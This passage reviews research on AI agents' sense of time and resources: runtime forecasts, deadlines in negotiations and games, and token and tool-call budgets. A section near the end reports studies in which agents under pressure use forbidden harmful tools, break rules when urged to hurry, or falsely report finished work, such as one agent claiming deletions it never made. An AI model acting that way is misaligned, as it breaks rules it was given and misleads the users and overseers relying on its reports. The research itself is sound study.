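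An agent also has little reason to use spare time if it wrongly believes it has nearly finished, and the preliminary studies suggest that agents are poor at recognising unfinished work. The studies used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from only its compiled version and documentation. After each run, the agent estimated its own score without seeing the hidden tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that passed less than half the tests. The later Opus 5 usually underrated its work. On one especially hard program, however, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5% respectively.

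### Forecasting how long a task will take

For the forecasting test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent the text of a task and asked how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the agent did the task with no requested duration or time limit. The length of that run is the agent's natural runtime for the task.

| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median natural runtime (minutes) | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast, as a multiple of runtime | Deviation |
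|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The last two columns measure different errors. If an agent forecasts twice the actual time for one task and half the actual time for another, its forecasts are right on average but its deviation is 2. Fable's forecasts roughly follow this pattern. They are only slightly too high overall, but individual ones can be far off in either direction. Sol's forecasts are more consistently too high, and a user could remove most of the bias by dividing them by three.

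Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it typically kept to requested durations within a factor of 1.18. To keep to a requested time, an agent has to watch a clock and stop, while forecasting requires it to predict how much work the task will involve, including errors it hasn't yet run into.

All three agents could distinguish long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts grew almost in proportion to natural runtime, with a slope of 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra.

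In the first preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tended to forecast about an hour and a half for every ProgramBench task, however long it actually took. Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes, which happened to be close to the 85 minutes its runs averaged. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its runs averaged 17.5. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so forecasts less than doubled when the actual time rose tenfold. ProgramBench tasks resemble one another more than the tasks in the full benchmark do, which may make them harder to tell apart, so the better forecasts on the full benchmark may not be due entirely to newer models.

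More information about the task didn't make forecasts more accurate overall either. In a second ProgramBench study, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the prompt alone, then with the program's documentation, and then with a chance to explore the program with tools. Sol's forecasts became longer as it got more information.

To explain why agents expect to take so long, Garikaparthi proposed that models know how long tasks take people but not how fast they themselves work. To examine this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol to forecast the same tasks for themselves, for another advanced AI agent and for a skilled human professional, in 4,100 separate sessions. Fable's forecasts for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small changes in wording, such as "finish" for "complete", moved the forecasts by only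 about 10%. So the models don't simply give the time a human would take when asked about their own.

On short tasks, neither model forecast that it would be faster than a person, but on long tasks both forecast that they would be about ten times as fast. How long people take may therefore still influence the models' forecasts for short tasks. This would fit the finding in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* that forecasts were most excessive for short tasks and came close to the actual time only for tasks lasting hours.

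The mix of tasks affects the size of the average error. The August post reported that Sol's forecasts were about seven times too high, compared with about three times in October. Exam questions made up a third of the earlier set of 235 tasks and less than a quarter of the final one, which may account for part of the drop. Differences in the tasks may also partly explain why Garikaparthi, whose tasks mostly took seconds, found larger errors than the October study, although the models differed too.

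A reader of the post objected that its main finding repeated Garikaparthi's. The reply was that many of Garikaparthi's tasks take less than a few minutes, while the new work tested whether the result held for current coding agents on much longer jobs. The agents still overestimate, but Fable and Astra now do so by a fairly small amount on average. Budgets may be different, since *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more they would need.

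### Estimating the time afterwards

Retrospection should be easier than forecasting, because the agent can look back at the whole run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took each agent's finished natural runs of 23 tasks and asked how long each had taken. They did this under five conditions, with two answers per run in each:

- **Oracle:** The agent continued from a copy of its finished session and had a tool that returned the elapsed time.
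- **Native:** It had the same session and its ordinary tools, but no elapsed-time tool.
- **Context-only:** It had the same session but no tools.
- **Replay:** The model received a reconstructed transcript outside the harness, including its reasoning.
- **Scrubbed:** The model received the transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or its encrypted reasoning.

The agents' estimates were almost exact with the elapsed-time tool. The estimates changed little across the next three conditions, so the agents could give a reasonable answer from the time cues already in the text, without the harness or any tools.

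Removing those cues made the estimates much worse. Sol's deviation rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Fable's nearly doubled and Astra's more than doubled, both to about 2.6. With a deviation of 2.6, a typical estimate for a ten-minute run would be either 26 minutes or just under 4. Astra also gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies, compared with 8 for Fable, and gave one only when asked again for its best estimate. Sol always gave a number although its estimates were the least accurate, so the fact that it answers doesn't show that its estimate is accurate.

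The size of this effect depends heavily on short exam questions, which made up 10 of the 23 tasks. Without them, the deviations in the scrubbed condition were 2.0 for Fable, 1.4 for Astra and 1.7 for Sol, whose fivefold error therefore came mostly from those questions.

The exam questions were probably hard to judge because the scrubbed transcripts left out the model's reasoning as well as clocks and timestamps. A run on a closed-book question is almost all reasoning, so the model saw little more than a question and an answer, with almost no text from which to infer how long it had thought. On tasks with tools, it could still see the commands and results. A test that removed the time cues but kept the reasoning would show more clearly how much the agents depended on each.

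These results give little support to the idea that the agents have an internal clock. All three became less accurate without the outside cues, so they weren't tracking elapsed time entirely on their own. Astra's accuracy on requested durations doesn't contradict this, because Astra could check a clock while it worked. Fable had the same tool and still missed 96% of the durations requested of it, so being able to read the time was not enough to make it keep to them.

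Yet the agents had some basis for their estimates. On tasks with tools, Astra typically estimated a ten-minute run at about 7 or 14 minutes, even from the scrubbed transcript. It may have judged the time from the amount of work it could see, as Wang and colleagues' Token-Time Hypothesis would predict.

In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, counting the visible events in a transcript ranked the runs by runtime at least as well as the agents' own estimates did. In Claude Code, the correlation with actual runtime was 0.91 for event counts and 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In Codex, it was 0.52 for event counts and 0.48 for estimates.

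*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reported that agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after adjusting for transcript length, and inferred that agents track more than the number of tokens. That may be right, but those agents could still see timestamps, which would explain the remaining correlation without any internal sense of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko are more cautious in the October paper and don't claim that the estimates add information beyond transcript length.

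The post also covers AI Village, a project in which several agents share a computer-use environment. When timestamps were available, the agents reported their working time accurately. But across 6,070 pauses in which they chose to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled. This is consistent with agents judging time poorly when they rely on text, since an idle agent produces almost none.

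The AI Village agents also appeared to copy one another's estimates. An agent's estimate was typically within 2 minutes of another agent's if it had already seen that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it hadn't. In one exchange, an agent reported more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

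## Experiments on how deadlines change an agent's decisions

Missing a requested time in AgentTime usually had little effect on an agent's score, which was often the same however long the agent worked. Missing a real deadline has worse consequences. An agent still haggling when a negotiation closes gets no deal, and one still planning its route across a road may be too late to avoid a car. Experiments with such deadlines test whether agents change their decisions as time runs out.

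### Negotiating a job offer against the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The offer covered seven topics, including salary, start date, location and holiday. Each agent had a secret table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it, and the tables left room for trades. For example, a long holiday gave the candidate up to 4,000 points and took at most 1,200 from the manager, while an early start did the same with the roles reversed. On each turn, an agent sent a message and usually a proposed contract. The other could accept it, make a counter-offer or walk away to an outside option worth 4,500 points.

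The negotiations had limits of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The harness counted the models' response time and also deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, so a 93-word message used 37 seconds. The agents were told this rule but had no clock to check. In one condition, they were told the limit once, at the start. In the other, every incoming message also began with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations at each limit in each condition. The table shows the percentage that ended in a deal, averaged over the three limits.

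| Model | Deals when told the limit once | Deals with a countdown | Messages per negotiation when told once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
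| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Sehgal and colleagues focus on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which ran ChatGPT at the time. Its agents made 12 deals in 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit once, and 97 with the countdown. The difference grew with the time available. With the countdown, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 0% to 8% at 240 seconds, and from 11% to 56% at 360 seconds.

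The countdown hardly changed what these agents offered. First offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined in both conditions, and the agents wrote about the same number of words. The countdown mainly changed how readily they accepted offers. Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of an agent accepting were about six times higher with the countdown, after adjusting for the limit and the value of the offer.

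A countdown did not help every model. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, it made as many deals with a countdown as without one, but its last offers got worse. Their average value to the two sides combined fell from 9,108 points to 6,457, which is less than the 9,000 the two sides could have had by walking away.

The bottom six rows are harder to interpret because those agents exchanged about three messages or fewer, which left them little chance to reach a deal whether or not they tracked the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B spent much of their time on reasoning. GPT-5.1 wrote messages averaging 216 words, which took 86 seconds each under a rule stated in its prompt. Writing such long messages with four minutes available is arguably a failure to adapt to the deadline, but it is different from failing to notice that time is nearly up.

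### Poor bargaining or poor timekeeping

GPT-5.1-chat-latest's 4% deal rate could mean that its agents couldn't find an acceptable contract in a handful of messages, or that they failed to act on how little time was left. To test which, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages and kept the points, outside options and rules the same. If the agents were weak bargainers, they should have failed under this limit too, but they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the five that failed, one agent chose to walk away before the messages ran out.

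The time limits allowed about as many messages. When told the limit once, these agents averaged 6.7 messages over limits averaging 300 seconds, or about one every 45 seconds. At that pace, even 240 seconds allows about five messages, which was enough for a deal 99% of the time under a message limit. Weak bargaining therefore can't explain the 4%. An agent can count messages by looking at the conversation but has to estimate seconds, so poor tracking of time is a much more likely cause.

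The comparison does not prove that cause, however. A message limit also removes the penalty for long messages, and "five messages" may prompt an agent to settle when "240 seconds" would not. Sehgal and colleagues therefore call the test a diagnostic contrast. They report it only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so they have not tested their suggestion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mainly because it bargained poorly.

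Follow-up runs in May 2026 tested the role of timekeeping more directly. The agents already had most of what they needed to estimate the time left, since they knew the limit and the speaking rate and could see the whole conversation. Some agents were told to calculate it before every reply by estimating the words exchanged so far, dividing by 2.5 words a second and subtracting the result from the limit. Others were reminded of the original limit with every message, but not told how much time remained. The two tests ran in separate batches, each with its own comparison runs. The table again gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

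| Model | Batch 1: limit once | Batch 1: limit repeated | Batch 1: countdown | Batch 2: limit once | Batch 2: own calculation | Batch 2: countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the limit helped two models a little and never matched the countdown. The agents had not simply forgotten that they had a deadline.

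When instructed to do the calculation, GPT-5.1-chat-latest went from making almost no deals to making more than it did with the countdown. It could evidently get a useful estimate from the text, as Wang and colleagues' Token-Time Hypothesis would suggest, but it did not do so unless told to. The instruction may also have helped because it ended by telling agents to base their strategy on the time they had left, advice that did not come with the countdown.

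GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the calculation. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, it did much worse, making deals in 21%, 52% and 60% of negotiations at the three limits, compared with 95% to 98% when it was given only the limit. They don't establish why, but the extra reasoning may have used up time the agents needed for bargaining.

An earlier test suggests that knowing the exact time left matters less than being urged to act. Instead of a countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest received the same note with every message, saying that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. It made more deals than with the countdown, although the note didn't include the time left. But because the note was the same near the start as in the last ten seconds, it made the model hurry without helping it judge when to act. Such a note would be poor advice wherever waiting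 brings better terms.

The benefit of the countdown doesn't depend on the artificial speaking delay. With no delay and a 30-second limit, GPT-5.1-chat-latest made deals in 1% of negotiations when told the limit once and in 84% with the countdown. In a second, harder negotiation over hiring an animator, it made no deals without the countdown and reached a deal in at most 5% of negotiations with it, which is too few to show whether the effect carries over.

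All the models in the experiment date from 2025, and none had a clock. Newer agents that can check the time may do better, since GPT-6 Astra had a clock in AgentTime and kept close to the requested times. The experiment also had no human negotiators for comparison.

### Thinking while the world moves

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that change while the agent is thinking, unlike these negotiations, where an offer stayed open while the other agent considered it. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers towards apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked, it prepares soup alongside a scripted partner. As in BombRush, tokens stand in for time. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest.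 If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing straight ahead, even into a wall.

Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- **Reactive:** DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, chooses a move at every step.
- **Planning:** DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length, if necessary over several steps, and then carries out a sequence of moves.
- **AgileThinker:** Both models run at once. R1 keeps planning, and towards the end of each step V3 looks at the current state of the game, reads R1's unfinished reasoning and chooses a move.

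The table averages their scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score observed.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent went from best to worst as the game sped up. Its plans were often sensible for the position it started from, but the snake had moved by the time it finished thinking. The reactive agent always answered in time, so speed did not affect it, but difficulty did. With the pace fixed at 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

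AgileThinker was the best compromise, but in Snake the planning agent outscored it at the slowest pace (0.96 to 0.83), and the reactive agent outscored it at the fastest (0.48 to 0.42).

The fastest setting, 4,000 tokens per move, was still slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so each move took roughly three minutes. Wen and colleagues also ran the games on a real clock, with six minutes per step, and AgileThinker again had the highest score in all three games.

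These results show how much slow reasoning can hurt performance, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model notices that it is running late, because each agent's design largely determined how long it thought before a move. Wen and colleagues also had to tune V3's share of each step by hand, and the best setting was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other games. When R1 was cut off at the end of its allowance, it usually had no move ready, and its average score was 0.01.

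Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model to decide when to stop thinking and move. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and their own versions of Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. Their games advanced one step every 50 to 400 tokens, far faster than Wen and colleagues' games. They distinguish losses caused by logic errors, where the agent makes a fatal move such as stepping in front of a car, from those caused by real-time errors, where the agent is still thinking when a car hits it.

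Different training led to different errors on a Frogger task that none of the models had practised, in which the game advanced one step every 50 tokens. A model trained in a game that waited for it lost every time because it acted too late. A second model had to act within 50 tokens, so it was never late, but it lost 76% of games through logic errors. Schneider and colleagues' model won 69% of games, losing 19% through delay and 12% through logic errors.

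They changed the training in three ways. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned, it received new game states during that reasoning, and the pace increased gradually. In Snake at 50 tokens per step, practice in moving games raised the score from 2% to 55%. Adding the new states raised it to 60%, and increasing the pace gradually raised it to 85%. At a slower pace of 200 tokens per step, the new states made the largest difference after the practice itself, raising the score from 56% to 94%. Each new state shows the model what has changed, but it could also work as a kind of clock because it arrives after a fixed number of tokens. The experiment doesn't separate these two uses.

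The trained model also earned an average of 83% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 18% for a version of AgileThinker built from the same small model. That doesn't show that it would beat the original AgileThinker, which used much larger models. The method also requires slowing the world down during training, which is possible in a game but not on a real road.

### Shortcuts, broken rules and false reports

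A deadline might also lead an agent to do things it would otherwise avoid, such as using a forbidden tool or describing unfinished work as finished. The evidence for this is limited. Researchers often combine a deadline with threats, high stakes or a task that the agent can't complete by permitted means, so the results can't show how much the deadline contributed.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each task came with a safe tool and a harmful one that the agent's instructions forbade. The agent then received up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last. Time was one of six kinds of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues counted a failure if the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

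Under time pressure, the models failed in 46.4% of scenarios on average, compared with 18.6% without pressure messages. Individual models ranged from 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 to 81.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five kinds of pressure produced similar average failure rates, from 42.8% for offers of greater power to 49.0% for financial trouble.

The increase from 18.6% to 46.4% can't be attributed to the deadline alone, because other parts of the "time" messages changed with it. As the stated deadline shrank from over six months to under an hour, the predicted loss from delay rose from less than 5% of operations to more than 95%. Progress checks went from monthly to every second, and the sender changed from an automated system to senior executives or the board. The run with pressure messages also lasted up to 156 turns, compared with 12 before any pressure, so the agent had many more chances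 to fail.

Another problem was that the safe tool always returned an error, so an agent that followed the rules could not finish the task at any deadline. PropensityBench therefore resembles a test with an impossible task more than a test with too little time. To measure the effect of a deadline, an experiment would need to offer a safe method that works but is slow, and change only the time available to use it.

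*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gives the clearest sign that urgency has an effect of its own. It compares several tactics an employee might use to press an agent into breaking a rule. When agents had no mandate to hold firm, appeals to urgency brought compliance with the rule close to zero in every model. With such a mandate, which the study calls "anti-adversarial", GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule in only 45% to 63% of urgent cases, compared with at least 96% under every other tactic. Qwen 3.5 Flash followed it every time. Some models may therefore be especially vulnerable to a plea to hurry. But with such a plea, as with the urgency note in the negotiations, the agent is told to treat time as pressing, so the experiment doesn't test what an agent does when it works out for itself that it is running late.

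Other research treats time as only one part of pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes pressure that builds as an agent's options disappear, its resources run down and the stakes rise. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception, groups time limits with penalties, users' expectations and high stakes, so a single score for that group would not isolate the effect of time limits.

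Evidence on misreporting is more recent, but it concerns pressures other than deadlines. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, and compared what each agent told the user with a record of what it had done. An AI judge found misleading reports in 25% of the runs it could classify for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. These figures pool six sources of pressure, including orders from authority, corrupted files and threats to the agent's future use. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned part of a playlist task after such a threat and didn't tell the user. A deadline may not have the same effect.

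AgentDecept's nearest equivalent to a deadline is a quota on how many times an agent can query a service. Agents from three model families worked for an especially long time under these quotas but produced comparatively few misleading reports. In at least one serious exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while trying to clear out a Gmail account and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. The quota restricted only its queries, so it could still have told the user that it had no queries left.

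## Experiments with limits on tokens, tool calls and money

An agent can track a token limit more easily than a deadline, because nearly everything that counts toward the limit is text it has written or received, and the harness can give it an exact running total. But to decide whether to carry on or give up, the agent also has to estimate how many tokens the rest of the task will take.

### Predicting the cost of the rest of a task

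In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested this judgment separately from the work. They let a model do a task without a budget limit and recorded what it spent on each turn. They then showed the same model the recording, adding one turn at a time, and told it the limit and the amount spent so far. Each time, the model had to give a range for how much more it would need, or answer "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within the limit. A run of ten turns produced nine predictions. Writing the estimates during the original run would have added to the spending the model was trying to estimate, although it would have been more realistic.

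The study used four environments:

- **Sokoban:** The agent pushes two boxes onto targets on an eight-by-eight grid, with a limit of 2,500 tokens. It can't pull a box back, so one bad push can ruin the puzzle.
- **Search-R1:** The agent answers questions that need several pieces of information, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench:** The agent fixes reported problems in software projects in at most 160 turns. The token limit for the predictions came from the median of each set of runs.
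- **Warehouse:** The agent manages an electronics distributor for about five months of simulated time, with limits on money, weeks and storage space. The demand figures come from a real company.

A Warehouse run has no natural point at which it succeeds, so Lin and colleagues gave each recorded run a cash target and limits. They chose these so that half of the runs met them.

A useful prediction has to be both correct and precise. For runs that succeeded, the interval score of a range that contains the actual remaining cost is:

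score = 1 − (top of range − bottom of range) / actual remaining cost

The score can't fall below zero. A range that misses the actual cost scores zero, and so does the answer "impossible". Suppose a run still needs 1,000 tokens:

| Prediction | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | Yes | 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8 |
| 600 to 1,400 | Yes | 1 − 800/1,000 = 0.2 |
| 400 to 1,600 | Yes | 0, because the range is wider than the cost itself |
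| 700 to 950 | No | 0 |
| Impossible | – | 0 |

Scoring becomes stricter as a run nears its end. A range 200 tokens wide scores 0.8 when 1,000 tokens remain and 0 when 200 remain.

The next table shows, as percentages, how often each model completed the task and how often its range contained the actual remaining cost (the hit rate).

| Model | SWE-bench success | Hit rate | Search-R1 success | Hit rate | Sokoban success | Hit rate | Warehouse hit rate |
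|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 | 30.3 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 | 22.3 | 71.1 | 36.5 | 51.6 | 45.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 | 23.2 | 53.9 | 20.7 | 39.1 | 8.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 | 44.3 | 68.0 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 | 6.5 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

The hit rates are easier to interpret than the average "reward" that the paper lists beside them. The reward must include something besides the interval score, because an average interval score can't exceed the hit rate, and Gemini's reward on Sokoban is 0.313 with a hit rate of 8.8%.

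Most of the predicted ranges did not contain the actual value. The models ran with reasoning off or at a low setting, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so current agents may predict better.

Success at a task was only weakly related to predicting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, which they describe in the introduction as between task success and hit rate, but later as between task success and judging whether a run would succeed. The 15 pairs of success and hit rates in the table have a correlation of about 0.44, but this falls close to zero without Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both. A developer choosing among the other four models could not have used their success rates to pick the one that best predicted its own costs.

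In Warehouse, the study also compared the models' estimates with a simple projection that assumes the agent keeps using resources at the same rate. For example, if an agent has spent $300,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the projection is that it will spend another $900,000. The models' estimates were usually more accurate than the projection for storage space, especially early in a run, but for money the projection was often just as accurate.

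### Optimism and late warnings

Ranges that missed the actual value were more often too low than too high. This held for all five models in all four environments, and the weaker models' estimates tended to be more optimistic.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, three of the five models did not correctly identify any failures, although they had little chance to because their runs typically lasted only two to four turns.

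Some of this lateness is unavoidable. "Impossible" counts as correct if the recorded run failed, even if the run was going well until the agent made the mistake that ruined it. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner is enough to ruin a run. A model that predicted success just before that push is marked wrong, although the puzzle may still have been solvable at that point.

The models' predictions changed as they saw more of a run, but did not always improve. Lin and colleagues score the choice between "feasible" and "impossible" out of 100, giving equal weight to both outcomes. Gemini scored 40 on Sokoban when only its first prediction counted and 62 when all of them did. In the same comparison, Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 48 to 35.

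Even these imperfect warnings could save tokens. The study calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run at the first "impossible". This would have saved between 28% of the tokens used in failed runs, for Opus, and 64%, for GPT-5.2. Overall success would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results differed greatly between environments, as the ranges across the five models show:

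| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers in runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–7 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 50–189 |

Nearly all the harm was in Warehouse, where GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "impossible" 176 times. Each run produced ten predictions, so those answers came from at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets. Stopping at the first "impossible" would therefore have ended more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's successful runs. The paper's false-abort rate for this case is only 13.8%, apparently because the denominator also includes predictions from failed runs.

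For coding, the rule looks much better, since it saved tokens without stopping a successful run. But Lin and colleagues checked only a sample of the predictions from coding runs, so they could have missed some wrong warnings. The savings also don't account for the tokens used to ask for an estimate on every turn, which would matter most in long runs.

### Training a model to predict its costs

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make these predictions on an easier, one-box version of Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples with correct answers. In some versions of the training, they also used reinforcement learning after this, which rewards the model for good answers of its own.

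Fine-tuning alone raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a run was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. The study concludes that the model already had this ability and needed to learn how to express it. But guessing would have scored 50% on this test, so the starting figure probably reflects answers in the wrong form as well as poor judgment. The test also doesn't show what the model learned to look for, which might be as simple as how many tokens a run had already used.

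Predicting the amount was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the actual amount 10.5% of the time. After fine-tuning, this hit rate depended largely on how wide the ranges in the training examples were. Training on ranges within 10% of the actual amount on either side led to a hit rate of 26%. Training on ranges of 1,000 tokens on either side led to hit rates of about 90% or more, but the midpoints of the predicted ranges were typically wrong by about 170%, which would be little use for planning.

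The best compromise came from training on examples with ranges of 30% on either side, followed by reinforcement learning. The hit rate was 47%, and reinforcement learning reduced the typical midpoint error from 54% to 28%. The paper's description of 47% as a ceiling applies only to this setup. Training the same model on other tasks gave hit rates of 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for costs in Warehouse.

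Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, even though a correct "impossible" earned only 0.2 points and a good range could earn up to 1.8. This strategy earned an average of 0.1 points on a test where half the runs were impossible. Even after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could make the model worse, and one version's hit rate fell from 53% to 13%.

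The trained skill did not transfer well. Models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when moved between Sokoban and Search-R1. On SWE-bench, the environment closest to ordinary coding work, the trained model produced no usable ranges. Training on a small puzzle therefore doesn't seem to give a model a general ability to estimate the resources a task will take.

### Why models underestimate costs but overestimate time

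*BAGEN* found that models underestimated what they would need, while *AgentTime* found that coding agents usually overestimated how long they would take. The same agent can make both errors, because a time forecast depends on speed as well as the amount of work. Suppose a task takes 6,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second, or 100 seconds. An agent that forecasts 4,000 tokens and five minutes has underestimated the tokens by a third and overestimated the time by a factor of three. Its two forecasts imply a speed of about 13 tokens a second. Models can easily make this mistake because they have no direct access to their own speed.

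The stated limit in *BAGEN* probably also pushed estimates down. A model that had used 1,500 of its 2,500 tokens could sensibly predict at most 1,000 more, because a higher figure would mean the run was impossible within the limit. The recorded run had no budget limit and could have used more than that. Agents in *AgentTime* made their forecasts without a limit.

Failed runs could have a similar effect. A model that predicts success will estimate the resources needed to finish, but a failing agent may keep using resources without finishing. *BAGEN*'s count of optimistic misses appears to include such runs.

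*AgentTime* asked for one forecast before the task, while *BAGEN* mainly asked for the remaining cost during it. This difference in timing may not matter much. In a pilot study on Sokoban and Search-R1, Lin and colleagues also asked for the total cost before the first move, and all five models still guessed too low more often than too high.

The length of the tasks doesn't explain the difference either. Sokoban and Search-R1 take only a few thousand tokens, and in the preliminary work for *AgentTime*, agents overestimated time most on short tasks. The difference in units and the presence of a limit are therefore more likely causes, though the models and their reasoning settings also differed. Asking the same agents to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

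### Showing agents how many calls remain

An agent that predicts its resource use poorly might still manage its budget well if it can see how much remains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the Budget Tracker, a countdown of tool calls. In web search, it shows the agent after every tool result how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. The run ends when either allowance runs out.

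The agent's instructions also give advice for different budget levels. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied searches at once and open up to three promising pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused search and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid the tool that is running out unless a call is essential.

| Task and model | Call limit | Score without tracker | Calls used | Score with tracker | Calls used |
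|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 8.5 | 12.8% | 9.6 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 6.3 | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 6.6 | 63.2% | 6.8 |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

The largest gain was in coding, where the tracker raised the share of problems solved by almost 19 percentage points with a limit of 50 calls, although the agent made about the same number of calls. Without the tracker, the agent solved 63% with a limit of 70 calls, so many of its failures at 50 probably happened because it ran out of calls before finishing or submitting a fix. An agent that sees the limit approaching can stop investigating and submit what it has.

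In web search, the tracker often led the agent to do more. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 30 or 100. It stopped when it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, with most of its allowance unused. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, adding the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. Some of these gains were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

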